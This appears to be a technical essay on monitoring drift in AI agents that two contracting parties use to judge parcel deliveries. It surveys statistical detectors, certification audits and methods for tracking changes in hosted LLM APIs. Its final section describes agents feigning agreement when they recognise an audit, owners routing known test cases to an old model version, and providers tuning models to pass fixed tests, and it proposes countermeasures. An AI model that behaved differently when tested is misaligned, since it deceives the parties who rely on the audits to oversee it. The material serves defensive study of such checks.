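S_t = S_{t−1} + (x_t − b − a)

Here b is a baseline error rate, usually the average so far, and a is an allowance for changes too small to matter. The detector raises an alarm when S_t exceeds its lowest value by more than a threshold λ.

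With a baseline of 5%, an allowance of 1 point and a λ of 10, each error adds 0.94 to the sum and each correct verdict subtracts 0.06. While the error rate is 5%, the sum falls by 0.01 per parcel on average. When the rate doubles, the sum rises by 0.04 per parcel on average, so the alarm comes after about 250 parcels. An agent that hasn't changed would still cause a false alarm roughly once in 12,000 parcels. Halving λ would halve the delay, but false alarms would come about every 1,300 parcels.

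If the baseline b is the average so far, a slow drift shifts b too, which is the usual weakness of moving baselines. Parties to a deal would do better to fix b at the rate they measured at signing.

All of these methods accept any stream of zeros and ones, so the parties can choose what a 1 stands for. If a 1 marks an event on which their verdicts differ, the detector monitors agreement, and the two agents only have to exchange verdicts. If a 1 marks a departure from f_0, the detector monitors constancy, and the owner has to keep running f_0, the version from signing, alongside the current one. If a 1 marks a wrong verdict, the detector monitors accuracy, and someone has to find out what happened to the parcel, which the other two choices don't require.

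### Disputes as labels

Most research on error-based detectors assumes that the correct label arrives right after each prediction. Bayram and colleagues consider this need for quick feedback the main difficulty with these methods. The need is even harder to meet under an agreement, because nobody investigates an ordinary parcel. The parties learn the facts mainly when they disagree, one of them complains and an arbitrator rules. The resulting labels arrive late and cover only contested events.

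The second problem is worse than it looks. Take the error rates e_A and e_B and the shared errors b from the formula for the disagreement rate (this b is not the baseline above). The share of disputes in which A turns out to be wrong is

(e_A − b) / (e_A + e_B − 2b)

B's share is the rest, so the two shares add up to 100% however good or bad the agents are. The table applies this to 10,000 invented parcels, assuming that every disagreement leads to a ruling.

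| Situation | A wrong | B wrong | Both wrong | Disputes | A wrong, among disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 500 | 500 | 300 | 400 | 50% |
| Forgers fool both agents | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 400 | 50% |
| B becomes more accurate | 500 | 350 | 300 | 250 | 80% |

Forgery nearly triples both agents' errors, but they make the additional errors together, so there are no additional disputes and a detector that relies on rulings can't detect the change. When B improves, A stays exactly as accurate as it was, and the two agents disagree less often because B avoids disputes it used to lose. A now loses four in five of the remaining disputes, and DDM would raise an alarm about A after about 85 of them. At 1,000 parcels a month, that takes more than three months, plus the time an arbitrator needs for each ruling.

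The table understates how selective real disputes are. The seller won't complain when the buyer's agent pays for a parcel that the seller's agent counted as missing. Neither side will pay for arbitration over a $40 parcel if it costs more than $40. A party can also concede its weakest cases before a ruling, which keeps its recorded error rate low.

Random checks avoid this bias. If the buyer phones 100 randomly chosen customers a month at $2 a call, the sample will include parcels that both agents accepted. Starting from 1,000 earlier calls with a 5% error rate, DDM would react to the forgery after about 180 more calls, which would take just under two months. A customer who wants a refund has a reason to lie, so the seller would have to agree to accept customers' answers as evidence.

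### Comparing old evidence with new

When labels are too slow or too expensive, a monitor can compare the evidence itself. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one measurement at a time. For each value v, it calculates what share of old events and what share of new events lie at or below v, and takes the largest gap:

D = max_v |F_old(v) − F_new(v)|

Suppose drones fly more slowly than everything else near the truce line and grow from 2% of flights to 30%. The share of flights at or below the drones' top speed then rises by 28 points. With 200 flights from each period, chance alone would produce a difference of more than 14 points only about 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm.

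Testing several measurements raises the chance of a false alarm. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) includes a version with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. For ten measurements, the cutoff in this example rises from 14 points to 17. Separate tests can still miss a change in how measurements combine, such as when low flights become mostly unlit but the overall shares of low flights and unlit flights stay the same.

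Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole events. It needs a measure of similarity k, which is 1 for identical events and close to 0 for very different ones. The squared MMD is then

average k within the old events + average k within the new events − 2 × average k between old and new

If the two sets come from the same distribution, an old event resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is near zero. Suppose k is 1 for two drones or two other aircraft and 0 for a mixed pair. The average is 0.961 within the old flights, 0.58 within the new ones and 0.692 between them, which gives 0.961 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.692 = 0.157. Shuffling the old and new flights together many times and recalculating each time shows whether chance could explain this result. Tan and colleagues at American Express reduce the computing time by calculating distances between small batches and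 applying a t-test to those distances.

A third approach is to train a classifier to tell old events from new ones, as in the earlier estimate of divergence. If it does better than guessing on events it hasn't seen, the evidence has changed. D3, a detector of this type, repeats this test on a sliding window of the stream. The parties can also examine and discuss the events that the classifier identifies as new.

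### What a monitor of inputs cannot see

All three methods compare P(x) at two times and can't detect a change in P(y|x) alone, such as the thefts by the dishonest couriers.

An input monitor can raise an alarm about bad addresses while two agents still follow f_0 and agree on every parcel. It raises no alarm when couriers steal or when the buyer installs a new model, because a new model doesn't change the photographs. An alarm is therefore a reason to look at new kinds of event, but the absence of one is not evidence that the agreement still works.

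Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gives this limit a precise form. Suppose that N events come from one of two periods, each equally likely, and a monitor must work out which. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates for the two periods, so guessing scores one half. For any monitor that uses only scores calculated from the evidence by a fixed rule,

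best balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + δ_N)

δ_N is the total variation distance between the two periods, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes for the N events. The proof has two steps. A classical result by Le Cam gives the best balanced accuracy as ½(1 + the distance between the *scores* in the two periods). And calculating a score from the evidence can't make two periods easier to tell apart than the evidence does, so that distance is at most δ_N.

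For one parcel and the bad addresses, δ is 0.25, because the share with good evidence falls from 75% to 50%, so the bound is 62.5%. With 100 parcels, counting those with good evidence identifies the period more than 99% of the time. For the dishonest couriers, δ_N is zero for any number of parcels, so no monitor can do better than chance. The theorem also covers a Page–Hinkley test on inputs and an agent's own confidence in its verdicts. If an agent always gives the same confidence for the same photograph, couriers starting to steal can't make it less confident.

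Sanderink doesn't present the impossibility as new, and credits earlier work for the distinction between real and virtual drift. The paper adds tests on two kinds of data. On 10,000 images, some blurred or otherwise corrupted, average uncertainty separated good conditions from bad with an AUROC of 0.955. AUROC is the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When only the answers changed, the images were the same, so the AUROC had to be exactly 0.500, and it was.

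The second test concerned a model that ranks up to 100 shares. The model's pooled uncertainty scored only about 0.55 at recognising bad trading days, while a cumulative-sum test on early, partial returns scored 0.796. The bound doesn't apply to those returns because they are outcomes. The evidence comes from one author's simulation on past prices, but the idea also applies to parcels, where the first customer complaints arrive long before an arbitrator's ruling.

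The bound leaves the parties two possible ways to detect drift. One is to examine the events as a set, because δ_N concerns all N events together. If a forger sends photographs of the same fake doorstep to 50 customers, each photograph may look ordinary even though the set contains far too many near-duplicates. A monitor could detect this by comparing the photographs with each other.

The seller can also detect drift from the verdicts themselves. If the evidence stays the same but the buyer's agent accepts 68% of parcels instead of 75%, the seller can conclude that the agent's rule has changed, even though nobody knows which parcels arrived. But the acceptance rate won't change if the flipped verdicts cancel out, as when an update flips 110 verdicts in 1,000, 55 in each direction.

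### When the error rate misleads

Labels make it possible to measure a model's error rate, but a change in that rate doesn't show whether a different rule would do better. In their 2022 work on retraining, Hinder and colleagues show that a fixed model's error and the best available model can each change while the other stays the same.

The dishonest couriers illustrate the first case. The agreed rule was wrong about 110 of 1,000 parcels at signing and 230 afterwards, so DDM would raise an alarm. But retraining would achieve nothing, because the best verdict for each kind of evidence hasn't changed.

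Suppose instead that the courier firm improves. Of the 850 parcels with everything in order, all but 10 arrive, and of the 150 with something missing, 100 arrive. The agreed rule is wrong about 10 + 100 = 110 parcels, as before, so an error-based detector finds no change, even though accepting every parcel would be wrong about only 10 + 50 = 60.

| Situation | Errors of the agreed rule | Fewest errors possible |
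|---|---|---|
| At signing | 110 | 110 |
| Dishonest couriers | 230 | 230 |
| Improved courier firm | 110 | 60 |

Hinder and colleagues' Theorem 3 gives conditions under which the error rate reliably shows whether retraining would help. If the lowest achievable error is the same in both periods, and the training method finds the best model given enough data, then the old model's error rises if and only if a newly trained model would do better. The error rate is unreliable in both parcel cases because the lowest achievable error changes. If the lowest achievable error rises, a detector may raise an alarm even though retraining won't help. If it falls, the detector may miss a chance to improve the model.

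A drift alarm that retraining can't resolve is useful to parties to a deal, though it is a nuisance to someone who maintains a single model. It shows the parties that reinterpreting the old evidence won't restore accuracy and that they need better evidence.

### The Window Dilemma

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) makes the more general objection that drift detection is itself ill-posed. A detector never has access to the distribution at a given moment, only to windows of past events, and whether it finds drift depends on where those windows begin and end.

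Suppose a measurement's average climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Comparing the first half of the period with the second understates the change, because the halves average roughly 2.5 and 7.5, a difference of 5 rather than 10. An earlier cut brings the first average closer to the starting value but moves the second further from the final value. The right cut depends on how the average moved, which is what the detector is meant to measure.

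Their second argument is that researchers usually can't check whether an alarm is correct. Real data streams don't come with a record of when drift occurred, so researchers often test a detector by whether a model that retrains after each alarm becomes more accurate. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this a fallacy because a detector that raises many false alarms also causes frequent retraining on recent data, which tends to improve accuracy anyway.

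They compared models on 11 data sets of 1,600 to 581,012 events, including electricity prices, weather and insect sensor readings. Some models started over whenever DDM, ADWIN or one of two input monitors (D3 and IBDD) raised an alarm. Others started over on a fixed schedule or retrained on all the data so far. The table gives some of the median ranks, where lower is better.

| Method | Uses a drift detector | Median rank |
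|---|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest | Yes | 2 |
| Aggregated Mondrian forest | No | 3 |
| Random forest, retrained on all past data | No | 3 |
| Random forest, retrained on recent data | No | 4 |
| Hoeffding tree with DDM | Yes | 9 |
| Hoeffding tree with ADWIN | Yes | 12 |
| Hoeffding tree, never reset | No | 13 |

The type of model mattered more than the detector. The adaptive forest did best overall, but it could learn after every event, while the two retrained random forests were updated only on a schedule. When all four forests followed the same schedule, one of the two retrained forests was the most accurate on every data set. Detectors still helped in some cases. On a stream of insect data that drifted slowly, naive Bayes, a simple model, reached 52.5% accuracy with the DDM detector, compared with 39.2% with scheduled resets.

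The advice to keep retraining suits agreements less well than these results suggest. An agent that retrains on everything may become more accurate but depart from f_0, and the other party wants to know whether it has departed. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that detection is still useful, but that it should aim to show where and how data change.

The argument about windows applies more strongly to a deal, because a seller who wants to blame the buyer's agent can try many windows until one produces an alarm. The parties should therefore write the windows, the test and the threshold into the agreement before either sees the data.

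### Detectors on planted drift

One way to check a detector's alarms is to plant known drift in the data. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffled each of seven real data sets to remove any existing drift, then introduced a change at a random point in the second half. They repeated this 50 times for each data set and type of change, and scored 14 detectors on how many changes each caught in time and how many alarms were false.

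The table shows average ranks among the 14 for three types of sudden change. In a label swap, events of one class get a different label while the evidence stays the same, which is pure real drift. In a feature permutation, the columns of evidence are swapped, as if a sensor reported speed as altitude. In the third type, one class becomes rarer.

| Detector | Label swap | Feature permutation | One class rarer |
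|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| STEPD | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| ADWIN | 7.1 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| DDM | 9.9 | 11.4 | 6.0 |
| Page–Hinkley | 10.1 | 12.9 | 11.6 |
| ABCD(X), which monitors inputs | 13.1 | 1.0 | 13.1 |

SEED, a relative of ADWIN, was nearly always the first to find a label swap. The input monitor came first for permutations on every data set and close to last for label swaps, as the theory predicts. It also did poorly when one class became rarer, which is less expected because label shift normally changes the mix of evidence too. An input monitor can therefore miss changes that are in principle visible in the inputs.

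These results support using error-based detectors when labels are available. But Cerqueira and colleagues gave every detector the right label immediately, and shuffling removed the seasonal patterns and trends that cause false alarms in practice. The benchmark also includes nothing like a stream whose only labels come from disputes. Its ranking of detectors is a better guide for monitoring disagreement between the parties, because they can record disagreement immediately for every event.

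### Ignoring harmless changes

Even a correct alarm can be useless if the change does no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, address this by testing whether a model's error has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. They calculate an upper limit U for the old error rate and a lower limit L for the new one, and raise an alarm only if

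L > U + tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences, which remain valid however often one checks them, unlike an ordinary confidence interval that someone checks after every event until it shows something interesting. Their method needs labels, but parties who exchange verdicts can apply it to how often they disagree. They would raise an alarm when the lower limit for the disagreement rate passes the 5% they agreed to tolerate, and ignore any change in the weather, the couriers or the mix of parcels that leaves the rate below 5%.

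*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes a test that needs no labels for new events. Several classifiers are trained to agree with the model on the original data but contradict it on the new data, much like the critic of Rosenfeld and Garg. If they find it much easier to contradict the model on new events than on events held out from the original data, then the original data don't determine how to classify the new ones. A shift towards familiar events shouldn't trigger an alarm, because the original data leave the classifiers little room to contradict the model on such events.

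Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to continuous streams in *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*. They split each batch of events in two and trained a copy of a group of models on each half with the predicted labels reversed. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare how much the models in each copy disagreed. The table shows results for one artificial stream of 90,000 events with sudden drifts.

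| Method | Average delay (events) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, neural networks | 365 | 1 |
| Disagreement, decision trees | 2,025 | 0 |
| DDM (needs labels) | 486 | 0 |
| ADWIN (needs labels) | 320 | 2 |
| Page–Hinkley (needs labels) | 249 | 1 |
| D3 (inputs only) | 728 | 44 |
| IBDD (inputs only) | 86 | 113 |

With neural networks, disagreement detected drift nearly as well as the methods that use labels. With trees, it was much slower, and on another stream it raised 18 false alarms, compared with none for the networks. Sá Neves and colleagues attribute this to the way trees add branches but hardly revise old ones, so a short round of training can't change their predictions enough to be informative. IBDD was the fastest, but it raised 113 false alarms, and both parties would soon ignore a monitor that did so.

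Tests based on disagreement reduce alarms about harmless shifts, but Sanderink's bound still applies to them when they use no new labels. If couriers steal but the photographs stay the same, the classifiers train on the same evidence and disagree as much as before, so the buyer will learn of the thefts only if someone asks the customers.

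## Testing the parties on fixed cases

The parties can choose a set of events, ask both agents for verdicts on all of them, and repeat the test later. They don't have to wait for a complaint or, like a drift detector, work with whatever events arrive. If the events stay the same, any change in the verdicts comes from a change in the agents or from random variation between runs.

### Meaning as a pattern of verdicts

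The certification procedure of Schoenegger and colleagues takes its idea of meaning from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist can ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note which prompt the speaker to assent and which to dissent. Quine called these two sets of situations together the word's stimulus meaning. He defined it for one speaker at one time, so it can change.

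In the procedure, events with public identifiers take the place of the linguist's situations. Each term goes through four steps:

1. Both agents give a verdict on every event in a sample: yes, no or neutral. A ledger that nobody can edit afterwards records the verdicts.
2. The auditor counts the events on which at least one agent said yes or no (n), those on which both did (k), and those on which one said yes and the other no (c).
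3. From c and k, the auditor calculates an upper limit u for the true rate of contradiction.
4. The term passes if u is at or below a threshold τ and the coverage, k/n, reaches a chosen minimum.

The agents then use only certified terms for decisions they have to agree on. Anyone with access to the ledger can repeat the calculation.

Allowing neutral verdicts weakens a deal because the parties can certify a term while leaving most cases undecided. Suppose the seller's agent gives a yes or no on 600 parcels, while the buyer's agent decides only the 60 easiest and stays neutral on the rest. Coverage is 10%, the minimum that Schoenegger and colleagues use in their simulations, and 60 agreements are enough to certify "delivered" at a 5% threshold. The parties must still determine whether payment is due on the other 540 parcels. They would do better to require a yes or no on every case.

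### How many cases a certificate needs

The upper limit in the third step is the Wilson bound, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion:

u = (p̂ + z²/2k + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k²)) / (1 + z²/k)

Here p̂ = c/k is the observed rate, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If the agents never contradict each other, the formula shrinks to

u = z² / (k + z²) = 2.71 / (k + 2.71)

This drops below 5% at k = 52, so two agents that agree on 52 cases in a row get their certificate.

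Schoenegger and colleagues' theorem says that the true rate for a certified term is then at most 5%, with a probability of at least 95%. But the Wilson bound is an approximation, and here it is slightly too lenient. Agents that really disagree on just over 5% of events will agree on 52 in a row with a probability of about 0.95^52, or 6.9%. An exact binomial test keeps this risk to 5% and needs 59 cases. The gap narrows a little when the test allows some contradictions:

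| Contradictions allowed | Cases needed, Wilson bound | Chance that a term with a true rate of 5% passes | Cases needed, exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 6.9% | 59 |
| 1 | 87 | 6.4% | 93 |
| 2 | 118 | 6.2% | 124 |

Testing six or seven more cases takes little extra work. A more serious problem is that the test limits how often a bad term passes, but not what share of the certified terms are bad. Suppose the parties test 1,000 terms with 52 cases each. On 900 of the terms the agents disagree slightly more than 5% of the time, and on the other 100 they disagree 1% of the time. About 62 of the bad terms and 59 of the good ones will pass, so more than half of the certified terms exceed the 5% threshold. A certified term is more likely to be good when the parties already had reason to expect agreement.

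In the same example, a test that allows no contradictions rejects 41% of terms whose true contradiction rate is only 1%. A larger test rejects fewer good terms. With 400 cases, the Wilson bound allows 12 contradictions, and even a term with a true rate of 2% passes about 94% of the time.

### Colour words and moderation labels

Schoenegger and colleagues first tried the procedure on simulated agents with six colour words. Each run used 400 events for the audit and 600 to measure disagreement afterwards, with a 5% threshold. Random noise made 5% of verdicts neutral and flipped 1% of the rest.

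| Agents' rules | Disagreement, all terms | Disagreement, certified terms | Terms certified, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Different on some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Randomly different | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The 2.1% in the first row is about what noise alone would produce, since either agent's verdict can flip. Agents with identical rules still lost more than two of the six terms, because each audit used only a sample of the events. In the last row, 95 of 100 runs certified nothing, so the 1.8% comes only from the other five. The fall from 40.7% mostly reflects agents that stopped using the vocabulary.

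They also tested two versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, as content moderators. Each version learned from 150 examples with a different mix of labels. With a threshold of 6%, "benign" and "sensitive" were certified, while "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" were rejected. On 50 new events, disagreement was 5.3% across all six terms and 2.6% across the two certified ones. Two terms and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons, so the lower figure rests on two or three contradictions. If every term had equal weight, the four rejected terms averaged about 6.7%, barely over the threshold. The test shows that the procedure runs on real language models, but it is too small to show how much the procedure helps.

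Unlike the simulated agents, a buyer and a seller also can't stop using "delivered" if it fails the test, because the payment depends on it. The procedure is most useful to them before signing, when they can still reword the clause, and later as a warning that they need to amend it.

### When a term loses its certificate

Certificates go out of date, so Schoenegger and colleagues add recertification, which repeats the audit on recent events and withdraws the certificate from any term that fails. In a simulation of 50 rounds, they introduced drift in round 10. With no further audits, disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. With recertification, it returned to about 2%, while the average number of certified terms fell from 4.4 to 3.5.

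The overall disagreement rate of 4.6% is still below the 5% threshold because it averages the drifted term with the others. If a single term caused the whole increase, the agents disagreed on roughly 13% of its events. Parties that monitor only the overall rate could miss this, so they need to test each term separately.

The paper sketches a renegotiation to recover a lost term. The agent with more yes-or-no verdicts on record counts as more "entrenched", the other agent adopts its reading, and both take a new audit. This brought the certified vocabulary back to 4.0 terms. For a deal, however, entrenchment is a poor way to choose a reading. If an update makes the buyer's agent confident about every parcel while the seller's agent stays neutral on doubtful ones, the buyer's new reading is adopted, even if only the seller's agent still follows f_0. The parties already have f_0 as a reference,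 and if they prefer another reading, their owners can sign an amendment.

### Auditing every month

If the parties repeat the 52-case audit every month and allow no contradictions, they catch large changes quickly, since a term that has drifted to 10% disagreement passes only 0.4% of the time. But errors near the threshold accumulate over repeated audits. A term with a steady 1% disagreement rate has only a 0.2% chance of passing twelve audits in a row, and a rejected term with a true rate of 5% has a 58% chance of passing at least once if the parties retest it every month for a year.

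The parties could divide the risk among the audits, but only if they fix the number of audits in advance. Keeping the total chance of a wrong pass at 5% over twelve audits would require 107 cases without a contradiction in each audit, instead of 59.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms when a language model grades another system's output. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate, repeated after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanging streams on one data set and 67% on another. Li's alternative did so in 3% on both.

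The alternative works like a series of bets. Suppose an agent departs from f_0 on 2% of the reference set at signing. The monitor starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 5.9 whenever the agent departs from f_0 on a randomly drawn case, and multiplies it by 0.9 otherwise. If the rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 5.9 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 1

so the bets are fair. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone looks. If departures rise to 10%, the stake typically gets there after about 36 cases. Li's version adjusts the size of the bets as results come in, and it watches for changes in both directions.

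Li also tried a Page–Hinkley test with a threshold tuned on unchanging streams. It had few false alarms but detected a subtle change of model version in only 8% and 40% of runs on the two data sets, compared with 97% and 83% for the betting test.

### Which party moved?

A rise in disagreement doesn't show which agent changed, or whether either did. Li mainly studies a similar problem, in which a company uses a language model as a judge to score every reply from its product. When the scores fall, the product may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter.

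The solution is a set of "anchors", which are old replies that people have rated. The current judge keeps rescoring them, mixed in with its live work, and the monitor tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings. The old replies stay the same even if the product gets worse, so only a change in the judge can move the gap.

A changed judge also distorts the live scores, so it can set off the product alarm. Li's rule therefore attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm or within a set number of items after it, called the guard window. In one test, Li told the judge to mark more strictly. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five live items, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs with a window of 50 items, and in 10 with a window of 300. On the second data set, the errors fell from 5 to 0. The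 method was unreliable with too few anchors. In a simulated change to the judge alone, with 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 live items, the rule attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

A buyer and a seller can use the verdicts they signed in place of the human ratings. They also have an advantage over the company because they can test both possible sources of drift on the same cases.

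| Disagreement on live events | Buyer's agent on the reference set | Seller's agent on the reference set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Departs from f_0 | Follows f_0 | The buyer's agent changed |
| Rises | Follows f_0 | Follows f_0 | The mix of events changed |
| Stays the same | Departs from f_0 | Departs in the same way | The agents changed together |
| Stays the same | Follows f_0 | Follows f_0 | Nothing changed, or the evidence now points to a different fact |

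The last row includes forged delivery photographs, which a reference set can't reveal because it tests only constancy and agreement.

These explanations are only likely. If an update changed the buyer's agent only on lockers, which make up a tenth of all parcels, a reference set of 200 would contain about 20 relevant cases, and the test could miss the change. Li notes the same weakness in the anchor test, which pools all topics and so has less power to detect a change confined to one. Finding one cause also does not rule out another. When both of Li's alarms go off within the window, the rule attributes the change to the judge even if the product also got worse.

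### Has the hosted model changed?

Many owners rent a model from a provider and can't see when it changes. They can test the model itself for changes more cheaply than by rerunning the whole reference set every hour.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token, a word or piece of a word, in reply. Some providers also return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which show how strongly the model favoured each. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over repeated requests in two periods and calculates

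S = (1/n) × Σ_i |ā_i(old) − ā_i(new)|

where ā_i is the average log probability of token i and n is the number of tokens. Shuffling the requests between the periods shows how large S would be by chance. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two rival methods.

Over more than four months, it flagged 37 suspected changes among 189 hosted models, but nobody knows how many were real. Two of the providers the researchers contacted didn't answer, and two declined to give details. Only 23% of the hosted models that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, returned log probabilities.

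*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for detecting changes that needs only the text of the reply. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. The odds between two tokens are e^(d/T), where d is the difference in their scores and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. A tie gives even odds, but at a T of 0.01, a change of only 0.05 in d makes them about 148 to 1. The same change would have no visible effect on the reply to a prompt with a clear favourite.

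To find border inputs, the researchers send short random prompts three times each and keep those that get different replies. Later they send five of these prompts again, three times each. If each prompt is still evenly tied between two tokens, it has a 25% chance of returning the same token three times, and all five do so only about once in a thousand checks. The researchers monitored 53 hosted models for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The provider's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for one Mistral model had started going to a larger model.

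A model can also change even when its name includes a date and supposedly refers to a fixed version. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 responses under six OpenAI model names over two months. Each response carried a "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration that produced it. The prompt, settings and account stayed the same, yet every name, including the dated ones, returned between 37 and 223 different codes. No single code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses.

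But the code is only a label from the provider, and its exact meaning isn't public. A new code might reflect new weights, or just another machine. Log probability tracking found no changes in the 19 OpenAI models it followed, though it covered an earlier period and was set to flag only large shifts. The codes are good evidence that a model name doesn't guarantee one fixed configuration, but weak evidence that behaviour changed. If configurations rotate this often, the parties should spread a test over several days, since a test run in one minute might reach only a few of them.

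### A changed model and changed verdicts

None of these tests checks how a model judges a parcel. A provider that moves a model to new hardware may shift its log probabilities and break ties between tokens without changing any verdict on "delivered". The research on version updates found that a new model can also reverse many verdicts, and a test using the letter "x" would raise much the same alarm in both cases. Chauvin and Le Merrer's group suggest using their test as a cheap first check that prompts a fuller investigation. For the parties, that would mean running the model on the reference set.

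Verdicts can also change while the model stays the same. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. Asking for an environmental activist's view instead of the founder's shifted the result by 85 percentage points. Rewording the question without changing its meaning shifted it by up to 28 points. These were small tests on one pair of texts, reported in a preliminary draft, so the effects may differ in size elsewhere. They still show why the parties should fix the wording of the question along with the cases, and test the complete agent, which includes the model, the instructions it uses for live work, and any definition file or tools.

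The seller therefore can't verify the buyer's agent by probing the same public model, because that wouldn't test anything the buyer added to the model.

### Old cases and new events

A reference set drawn when the agreement is signed reflects the mix of events at that time, so it can't test the parties well on events that were rare then but are common now, such as the drone flights.

The parties can guard against this by giving each kind of event its own quota of test cases. If the disagreement rate is below 5% for every kind, no mix of those kinds can push the total above 5%. Showing this for ten kinds takes 590 cases without a contradiction, or 1,040 if the 95% confidence has to hold for all ten together. Events from the real stream won't fill the quotas for rare kinds, so the parties would have to look for examples or make them up.

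Quotas don't help with unforeseen kinds of event. Li recommends refreshing the anchors from time to time and labelling them by the current standard. In a deal, a verdict on a new kind of event adds to f_0, so both owners must sign it. A new verdict on an old case is an amendment, and the parties should keep the old verdict on file to show what changed.

Fresh cases have the opposite problem. Recertification uses recent events, so a term can fail because an agent changed or because the events did. Running the recent events through the versions from signing, as with the dark winter photographs, separates the two causes:

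| Agents | Events | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| From signing | From signing | 2% |
| From signing | Recent | 6% |
| Current | Recent | 8% |

In this invented example, the new events account for 4 of the 6 additional points and the changed agents for 2. If a provider has withdrawn an old model, the parties can no longer obtain the middle row. They then have to use both the old cases, to see whether an agent has changed, and the recent ones, to see how often the agents disagree now.

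The parties also have to keep the test cases out of the agents' training data, because an agent that has memorised a case will get it right even if it misjudges similar ones. Training on other cases from the time of signing helps to preserve an agent's verdicts, so the parties need two separate collections from that time, one for training and one for tests.

### Words in combination

Schoenegger and colleagues warn that two agents may pass the tests for "high" and for "risk" and still disagree about "high-risk". Their guarantee covers one term at a time. If payment requires goods that are delivered, undamaged and on time, and the agents disagree on up to 5% of events for each term, they may disagree about payment in up to 15% of events.

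That sum works only when a clause joins its terms with "and". Quine's rabbit example shows how other combinations can go wrong. A speaker for whom "gavagai" means "rabbit" and one for whom it means "attached part of a rabbit" would assent in the same situations, since one is never present without the other, but they would give different answers if asked how many gavagai there are. Two agents might likewise agree on every parcel in a reference set of single-box orders, even though one counts each order as a delivery and the other counts each box. If a clause pays the courier $5 per delivery, the first agent would calculate $5 for an order of three boxes and the second would calculate $15.

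The remedy is to test the whole clause as if it were one term, including cases that involve awkward combinations of its terms. Each clause then needs at least 59 cases of its own, which is manageable for one contract but not for everything two agents might say to each other.

### Agents that know they are being tested

All of this assumes that an agent answers the test as it would a live case. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could feign agreement to get a term certified and exploit the difference later. They consider this unlikely with current systems, because the agent would have to recognise the audit, keep up the deception and switch back afterwards.

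That reply covers a model that deceives on its own initiative. A dishonest owner could cheat on the test much more easily. Both sides know the fixed reference set, so a few lines of code could send those cases to the model version in use at signing and all other parcels to a stricter one. An agent could also copy the other's verdicts from the ledger, unless both have to submit their answers before either can read them.

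Ristea and Mavroudis discuss a similar problem, in which providers tune a changed model to pass known tests. They propose a public set of test questions and a private set that changes over time. If a model's answers to the public set stay the same while its answers to the private set change, the provider has probably adapted to the test. An arbitrator could do this for parcels by making new variants of the signed cases, such as another blurred photograph of another door, and mixing them with live work at random times. The variants would have to be close enough to the originals that nobody could dispute their verdicts under f_0.

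A stronger method is attestation, in which secure hardware runs the model and signs each answer with a key tied to the exact configuration. The seller could then check that the same configuration produced the judgments on both the reference set and last week's parcels. The signature would have to cover the agent's instructions as well as its model, and the provider would have to take part. Ristea and Mavroudis say the key management this requires doesn't yet exist for AI systems.

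Until it does, the best way to check the test is to compare its results with the agent's live verdicts. If the buyer's agent accepts every blurred photograph in the reference set but rejects a third of the blurred photographs that couriers send, the seller has good reason to ask whether the same agent judged both.
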